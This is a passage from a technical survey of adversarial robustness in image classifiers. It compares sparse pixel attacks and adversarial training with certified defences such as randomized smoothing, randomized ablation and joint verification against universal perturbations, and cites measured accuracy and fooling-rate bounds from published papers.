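A more general result assumes independent coordinates but no particular kind of noise. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) quotes a concentration inequality showing that at most a share exp(−b²/d)/p of inputs are more than b changed coordinates away from a region of probability p. If a classifier with d = 784 input coordinates is wrong on 1% of inputs, an attacker can reach an error from 99% of inputs by changing at most 85 coordinates. The altered input is always one that the data distribution could have produced, so a limited pixel range does not help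 the defender. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) turns this existence result into attacks that run in polynomial time.

All these results rely on independence, which is a weakness because neighbouring pixels in real images are strongly related. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) gives conditions, based on how concentrated the data are, under which classifiers robust to sparse changes exist, and derives a certificate from those conditions.

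### Sparse attacks on trained networks

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports the most recent measurements and introduces an attack called GRS. GRS repeatedly swaps some of the changed pixels for others, using the gradient to suggest swaps, and keeps a swap only if it actually brings the image closer to misclassification. The table gives the accuracy that remained after running GRS and the three attacks in sparse-AutoAttack, the previous standard, on each image. Here k counts pixels, and an attack can change each pixel's three colour values to anything within the normal range.

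| Images and network | Training | Pixels changed | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 5 of 1,024 | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 10 | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Adversarial, small changes to all pixels | 20 | 3.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Adversarial, sparse (sAT) | 20 | 31.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Adversarial, sparse (sTRADES) | 20 | 56.3% |
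| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 20 of 50,176 | 15.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 50 | 2.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Adversarial, small changes to all pixels | 50 | 6.1% |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S12 | Adversarial, small changes to all pixels | 50 | 23.4% |

Adversarial training can help even against a kind of attack it doesn't target. The CIFAR-10 network trained against small changes to all pixels withstood about four times as many changed pixels as the ordinary one before its accuracy fell to around 5%. Attackers who limit the total change also have to spread it more widely after adversarial training, according to *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026).

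Shamir and colleagues expected adversarial training not to affect whether sparse adversarial examples exist. For ten classes, their argument requires changing 11 values, or fewer than four whole pixels. Yet the attacks fooled the sTRADES network on no more than half of the images, even with 60 changed values. The attacks may have missed some successful perturbations, but the limited range of pixel values, which the argument leaves out, probably explains much of the gap.

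The Gaussian mixture doesn't match the data either. For d = 3,072, the threshold of 0.4√d is only 22 values, and even with a clean error of 1% it would be at most about 52. A network that still classifies 56% of images correctly after 60 changes must be using evidence that the mixture lacks. In a real image, the surrounding pixels can show that an altered pixel doesn't belong.

The linear estimate of 22 pixels for ImageNet is close to the measured result, in which changing 20 pixels reduced the accuracy of the ordinary ResNet-50 to 15%. However, the linear model poorly predicts the effects of individual pixels. On images that this network still classified correctly after up to 1,000 steps of a search, the correlation between the predicted and true effects of changing one more pixel was −0.21. Turning a pixel from black to white is a step of length √3, almost nine times the assumed distance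 to the boundary, so curvature can easily outweigh the gradient.

The effects of different pixels nevertheless add up almost exactly. The effect of swapping one pixel for another had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the sum of the effects of removing the first and adding the second. An attacker can therefore improve a set of pixels one swap at a time without a useful gradient. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* illustrates this with a model in which 50 of 1,024 pixels are helpful. The attacker is limited to 20 pixels and needs ten helpful ones. Random swaps succeed after about 300 attempts on average if the attacker keeps every improvement. If the attacker accepts every set and the gradient gives no information, success takes at least about 70 million attempts.

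Testing a defence with only gradient attacks can make it look much stronger than it is. The sTRADES network kept 80.5% accuracy under the stronger of two gradient attacks, but only 61.4% under a random search without gradients. The network had been trained against the same type of gradient attack, which *Sparse-PGD* (2024) describes.

Training against sparse attacks also takes a lot of computation. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, compared training with one attack step per image and with 20 steps. Under sparse-AutoAttack limited to 20 pixels, sAT had an accuracy of 0% when trained with one step and 36.2% with 20 steps, while sTRADES had 31.0% and 61.7%. One network trained with single steps correctly classified 90.4% of images altered by the one-step attack but only 77.5% of unaltered images, and stronger attacks reduced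 its accuracy to zero. Zhong and colleagues found that the single step chose the wrong pixels, so adjusting the size of the changes could not fix the training. Softer labels and a smoother training loss narrowed the gap between one-step and 20-step training.

Truncation also helps real networks. Beliaev and colleagues built it into the first layer of an MNIST network, where each neuron discarded its ten largest and ten smallest products, and then trained the network on sparse attacks. When an attack could change eight pixels to values far outside the normal range, the network's accuracy was 59% after 5,000 queries per image. The same network trained the same way but without truncation fell to 0% with three changed pixels. On CIFAR-10, truncation raised the accuracy under an eight-pixel attack from 26% to 53%. These figures would probably be lower under a longer attack, since the accuracy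 of the truncated MNIST network fell from 86% after 300 queries to 59% after 5,000.

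## Networks with certificates: proved upper bounds on success

The upper bounds in earlier sections require a convex score or a limit on how fast the gradient changes, and few trained networks have either. A certificate proves that no perturbation of length at most ε changes the label a particular network gives a particular input. The fraction of test inputs without a certificate is therefore an upper bound on the network's fooling rate on that test set for perturbations of this size.

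### From single inputs to a fooling rate

Suppose a network classifies 670 of 1,000 test images correctly, and a verifier (a program that searches for certificates) certifies 490 of them at budget ε. An attacker can then fool the network on at most 180 of the 670 images, or 27%. Papers usually report certified accuracy, the share of all images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies. Among correctly classified images,

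$$\text{fooling rate}\;\le\;1-\frac{\text{certified accuracy}}{\text{accuracy without an attack}} .$$

The bound counts every image without a certificate as a successful attack, although many of these images may be safe. A conservative verifier may fail to certify an image on which no attack can succeed, whereas an exact verifier eventually decides every case.

Each certificate covers all perturbations of length at most ε, including those in any subspace V. The bound therefore holds for every V, even if the attacker picks a new subspace for each input. But the bound is the same for a single line as for the whole space. If a linear classifier has a margin of 1 at some input, a certificate against all perturbations cannot cover a budget above 1, although an attacker restricted to a subspace with an alignment of 0.1 needs a budget of 10. The defender has to know V to prove the larger figure.

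### Voting under Gaussian noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify classifiers without analysing the network at all. They start from any base classifier h and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that h gives most often. If this label has probability at least p > 1/2, no perturbation shorter than

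$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

changes the label that g returns.

To prove this, fix a perturbation δ and ask which base classifier, among all those with probability p at x, loses the most votes when the centre of the noise moves from x to x + δ. The worst one has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the move, its probability for the original label is

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|/\sigma\big),$$

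which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R. This worst case also shows that no larger radius follows from p alone.

In practice, p has to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues ran a ResNet-50 on 100,000 noisy copies of each of 500 ImageNet images and used a lower confidence limit for p, so each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The table converts their results into bounds on the fooling rate, using the best σ they tested for each budget.

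| Budget | σ | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy | Fooling rate at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 27% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% | 35% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 57% | 19% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 44% | 12% | 73% |

With so few images, the first bound could be about 31% for ImageNet as a whole. It is still a strong result. By the rough figure used earlier, a typical image is only 0.2 from an ordinary network's boundary, so a budget of 0.5 would fool such a network on most images.

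### Noise inside a known subspace

The proof does not depend on the dimension d, so it is easy to adapt to an attacker confined to V, although the paper does not do this. For a fixed x, restricting the base classifier h to the points x + u with u in V gives a classifier with k input dimensions. If the noise also stays in V, the theorem applies to this restricted classifier, so no v in V shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) changes the label.

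The formula for the radius is the same, but the noise is much shorter. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 1.16 in both cases. For a colour photograph with d = 150,528, noise in all coordinates has a typical length of σ√d, or 194, compared with σ√k, or 5, for noise in a subspace with k = 100. The base classifier usually recognizes an image with subspace noise much more easily, so p tends to be higher and the smoothed classifier loses less accuracy.

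For a linear base classifier, this certificate is exact. Noise in V adds a normal variable with standard deviation ασ to the score, where α is the alignment, so p = Φ(m/(ασ)) for an input with margin m. The certified radius is then m/α, which is the budget that the half-space formula requires. With noise in every direction, the radius is m. For an input with a margin of 0.2 and an alignment of 0.1, the certified radius is 2 with noise in V and 0.2 with noise in every direction.

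Because p is estimated by sampling, the certified radius can understate this gain. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the lower confidence limit for p stays slightly below 1, which caps the radius at about 3.8σ. With σ = 0.5 the cap is 1.9, slightly below the 2 in the example. A defender who needs larger radii can raise σ, which reduces accuracy less when the noise has only a few directions.

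The gain is larger still if the attacker controls k known coordinates and can change each by a limited amount. Changing k coordinates by t each gives a perturbation of length t√k. A radius of 1.16 covers changes of up to 0.116 to each of 100 coordinates, or about 30 of the 255 brightness levels. If the attacker controls all 150,528 coordinates, the same radius covers changes of less than one level to each.

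However, the certificate gives no protection outside V. Suppose the base classifier depends only on the input's component along one direction u orthogonal to V. Noise in V never changes its label, so p is 1 and the radius in V is infinite. Yet a tiny step along u may change the label of an input close to the boundary. The certificate can also fail to cover a perturbation that combines a step in V with a small step outside it, because the outside step moves the input to a different slice, where p may be much lower.

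A defender can compromise by using strong noise in V and weak noise elsewhere. Rescaling the coordinates before applying the theorem shows that a perturbation with parts v in V and w orthogonal to it leaves the label unchanged if

$$\frac{\|v\|^2}{\sigma_V^2}+\frac{\|w\|^2}{\sigma_\perp^2}\;<\;\Phi^{-1}(p)^2 .$$

With σ_V = 0.5, σ_⊥ = 0.01 and k = 100, the noise in the colour photograph has a typical length of 6.3. If p is still 0.99, the radius remains 1.16 in V and is 0.023 outside it. The smaller radius gives little protection outside V, but a defender who is sure of V may not need any there, for instance when the attacker controls 50 known inputs out of 500.

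### Classifiers that ignore most directions

In most published work on subspace smoothing, the classifier instead projects the input onto a subspace P that contains most of the variation in the data, then adds noise inside P. The projection Π_P removes any part of a perturbation orthogonal to P. If smoothing in P gives a radius R, the certificate therefore covers every perturbation δ with ‖Π_P δ‖ < R, however large δ is. An attacker restricted to directions orthogonal to P has a fooling rate of zero at any budget.

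Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, tested this idea on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-32, keeping 200 principal components of each colour channel. They got good results when the noise in P had about half the total length of ordinary smoothing noise. At a radius of 1, ordinary smoothing with adversarial training reached 35% certified accuracy with about 50% accuracy on clean images. The projection gave the same certified accuracy with about 65% accuracy on clean images. At very small radii ordinary smoothing was better, because the projection itself reduces accuracy somewhat.

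By the formula above, the fooling rate at a radius of 1 is at most about 30% for the older network and about 46% for the new one. The new network's bound is higher only because it gives more correct answers when there is no attack. It guarantees as many correct answers under attack as the older network does, so it is still preferable.

Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, measured the gain by the volume of the certified region inside the cube of possible images. On CIFAR-10, they kept 450 of 3,072 dimensions. Accuracy fell from 87.8% with ordinary smoothing to 85.8%, and the median certified volume rose from 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ to at least 10⁻³¹⁷⁵. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, they kept 150 dimensions. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.4%, and the median volume rose from 10⁻⁴²⁸⁰ to at least 10⁻¹⁵⁷⁸.

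In 3,072 dimensions, a 10¹²⁰²-fold increase in volume is equivalent to making a ball's radius about 2.5 times as large. An attacker who can use every direction gets no weaker, because the radii inside P were similar to those of ordinary smoothing. The certificate improves on ordinary smoothing against attackers whose directions lie mostly outside P. In a random subspace with 31 dimensions, 1% of the total, typically no direction has more than about 47% of its length in P, so an attacker restricted to that subspace needs a perturbation at least about 2.1 times the certified radius.

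Attacks outside P threaten ordinary networks. Pfrommer and colleagues attacked an unprotected CIFAR-10 network using only the roughly 2,450 directions that together hold 1% of the variation in the images. With a limit on each pixel, the attack needed about four times the budget of one that could use every direction to reach similar success. By the √(d/k) rule, an attack confined to a random subspace of that size would need only 12% more under a Euclidean limit. The low-variation directions are thus poor ones for an attacker, but the network still responds to them, even though they contribute almost nothing to what an image shows.

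### Certificates against sparse attacks

A sparse attacker who may change any k pixels has no single subspace that the defender could fill with noise. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, hide pixels instead. Their classifier makes many copies of the image, each with e randomly chosen pixels visible and the rest marked as missing, and takes a vote over the labels that a base network gives to the copies. With d pixels, a copy shows none of the k changed ones with probability

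$$\binom{d-k}{e}\Big/\binom{d}{e}.$$

A copy that shows none of the changed pixels is the same before and after the attack, so its label is too. Let Δ be the probability that a copy shows at least one changed pixel. The attack can reduce the winning label's share of the vote by at most Δ, so it cannot change the winner if that label's original share p exceeds 1/2 + Δ.

For MNIST with e = 45, eight changed pixels give Δ = 38%, so the base network has to classify at least 88% of the copies correctly. Showing more pixels makes the base network more accurate but increases Δ. Going from 45 to 100 visible pixels raises accuracy from 96.7% to 98.8% but lowers the median certificate from eight pixels to four.

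Marking removed pixels as missing, as Levine and Feizi do, strengthens the certificate. An earlier method by Lee and colleagues replaced them with random values, so the base network had to infer which pixels were real. The median change it certified against was four pixels on MNIST and one colour value on ImageNet, compared with 16 whole pixels on ImageNet for Levine and Feizi.

*Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) avoids random sampling by dividing the pixels among small networks, so that each pixel is visible to only one of them, and having the networks vote. Changing one pixel can switch at most one vote, which narrows the lead by at most two. If 70 networks vote for "frog" and 30 for the runner-up, an attacker who changes fewer than 20 pixels can't change the result. A run-off between the two leading labels also uses the networks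 that voted for neither. The design extends the majority vote over single coordinates that worked in the Gaussian mixture. Its guarantee also covers attackers who alter the same pixels in the training data.

The table gives the number of changed pixels that each classifier provably withstands on at least half of the test images. The middle method uses the same ablation with a tighter analysis that Jia and colleagues published in 2022.

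| Method | Images | Pixels | Accuracy without an attack | Fooling rate at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, 2019 | MNIST | 8 | 96.7% | 48% |
| Ablation, 2019 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 78.3% | 36% |
| Ablation, 2019 | ImageNet | 16 | 61.0% | 18% |
| Ablation, 2022 | MNIST | 10 | 93.1% | 46% |
| Ablation, 2022 | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 64.7% | 23% |
| Separate networks | MNIST | 12 | 87.2% | 43% |
| Separate networks | CIFAR-10 | 13 | 62.4% | 20% |

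The low bounds for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet partly reflect low accuracy, since an image the classifier gets wrong before any attack doesn't count as fooled. Pal and colleagues also point out that a median describes only one point on the curve of certified accuracy against budget.

Knowing more about the attacker helps here too. An attacker who can change any 24 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image has about 10⁴⁸ possible sets to choose from. If the pixels must form a rectangle of known shape, there are at most 1,024 positions. A method designed for such patches certified 72.7% of images against the 24-pixel rectangle that was easiest to certify, but 0% against the hardest. The vote by separate networks certified 41.6% against any 24 pixels, whether or not they formed a rectangle.

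### One vector for many inputs

A certificate against all perturbations also covers universal ones, but it gives the attacker too much credit. Certifying each input separately asks whether *some* vector fools the network on that input, and different inputs may need different vectors. For n inputs, write F_i(v) = 1 if v fools the network on input i and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\max_{v}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n F_i(v)\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\max_{v}F_i(v).$$

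Certifying each input separately gives an upper bound on the share of inputs that can be fooled when each gets its own perturbation. A single fixed vector may fool a much smaller share. In the slab example with a budget of 0.5, even perfect separate certificates give a bound of 50%, while the best fixed vector fools the classifier on only 25% of inputs.

A verifier can use such conflicts even if it has only lower bounds on the network's scores. Suppose it has proved that the score after the perturbation is at least 1 + 2v₁ at one input and at least 1 − 2v₁ at another, where v₁ lies between −1 and 1. Either score alone might reach zero, but the first can do so only if v₁ ≤ −1/2 and the second only if v₁ ≥ 1/2, so no single vector fools the network on both inputs. With many inputs, an integer program can find the largest number of such conditions that one vector satisfies. Zeng, Shi and colleagues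 studied this kind of certification in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (2023).

Earlier joint verifiers used the links between the inputs but not those between the hidden layers, according to *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (Banerjee and Singh, 2024). The paper's verifier, RACoon, uses links at every layer and was substantially more precise on a range of networks.

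The first layer shows why it helps to verify images jointly. Suppose a neuron's input is 3 higher for image A than for image B. Adding the same v to both images leaves this difference unchanged, and a ReLU can shrink it but can't reverse or enlarge it. So for every v, the neuron's output for A exceeds its output for B by 0 to 3. A verifier that treats the two images separately might allow an output of 0 for A and 5 for B, which no universal perturbation can produce. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) applies branch and bound to such joint problems, splitting a hard problem into smaller cases and bounding each one.

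A joint bound holds for the images in its batch, but averaging joint bounds over many random batches gives an upper bound, apart from sampling error, on the best success rate a single vector v can achieve on the whole population. This is because the attacker can tailor v to each batch, so the best rate on a random batch is, on average, at least as high as the best rate on the population. The bound doesn't limit an attacker who can choose a different vector from a subspace for each image, even if the subspace is a line.

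### How far the proofs are from the attacks

Exact verifiers can determine the true rate at which single-pixel attacks fool small networks. Comparing this rate with the upper bound from a proof that needs less computation shows how loose the bound is. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) made this comparison in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, using the first 100 test images of each dataset. "PGD" marks networks adversarially trained with projected gradient descent.

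| Network | Correct | Truly robust | Proved by the cheaper method | True fooling rate | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, PGD | 99 | 97 | 94 | 2% | 5% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, PGD | 94 | 93 | 57 | 1% | 39% |
| MNIST, medium convolutional, PGD | 99 | 94 | 43 | 5% | 57% |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 97 | 94 | 0 | 3% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, PGD | 70 | 61 | 0 | 13% | 100% |

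The method that needs less computation is a relaxation, which replaces each ReLU with linear upper and lower bounds and carries these through the network. For a linear function of the input, it finds the worst attack on t pixels exactly by adding up the t most harmful changes. But the most harmful pixel differs between neurons, and the relaxation assumes that every neuron's worst case happens at once, when an attacker who changes one pixel can cause only some of them. The bounds therefore get looser with each layer, and for the larger networks they are too loose to prove anything.

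The relaxation becomes much more precise if the attacker controls only a known, small set of pixels. The exact verifier CoVerD uses this by covering all possible choices of t pixels with larger sets, trying to prove each set safe, and splitting those where the proof fails. With the new relaxation, CoVerD ran between 1.2 and 7 times as fast on its hardest test cases. It still had a limit of five hours per image on eight GPUs, and these networks are far smaller than those in common use.

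Smoothing works for large networks because it needs only their outputs, and its certificates are fairly close to what attacks achieve. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gradient attacks on a smoothed ImageNet network succeeded on 17% of certified images at 1.5 times the certified radius R and on 53% at 2R. So for about half of the images, the distance to the boundary is between R and 2R. The attacks may have missed shorter perturbations, which could explain part of the remaining gap.

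The larger drawback of smoothing is lower accuracy. The network in this test classified about 67% of clean images correctly, while an ordinary ResNet-50 reaches about 76%. The CIFAR-10 network with a curvature penalty had a proved limit close to its measured rate, but its accuracy was only 56%.

The gap between proof and attack is wider for randomized ablation. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi certified a median of eight pixels, while the strongest of ten runs of a black-box attack needed a median of 31 on the same classifier. With 45 visible pixels per copy, the certificate can't exceed 11 pixels even if the base network makes no mistakes, because with 12 changed pixels, more than half of the copies show at least one of them. In the worst case, which the proof must cover, every such copy votes for the wrong label. With 31 changed pixels, about 85% of the copies show at least one, but the average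 is fewer than two per copy, and the base network often still classifies the digit correctly. A better attack might need fewer than 31 pixels, so the true median could be anywhere between eight and 31.

The networks trained to resist sparse attacks, discussed in the previous section, have no certificates, and better attacks can only lower their measured accuracy under attack. The vote by separate networks has a guaranteed accuracy of 41.6% against attacks on 24 pixels, a figure that better proofs can only raise. Comparing the two accuracies therefore doesn't settle which classifier is more robust. But the certified classifier is clearly worse for ordinary use, because each of its networks sees only five or six of the 1,024 pixels.
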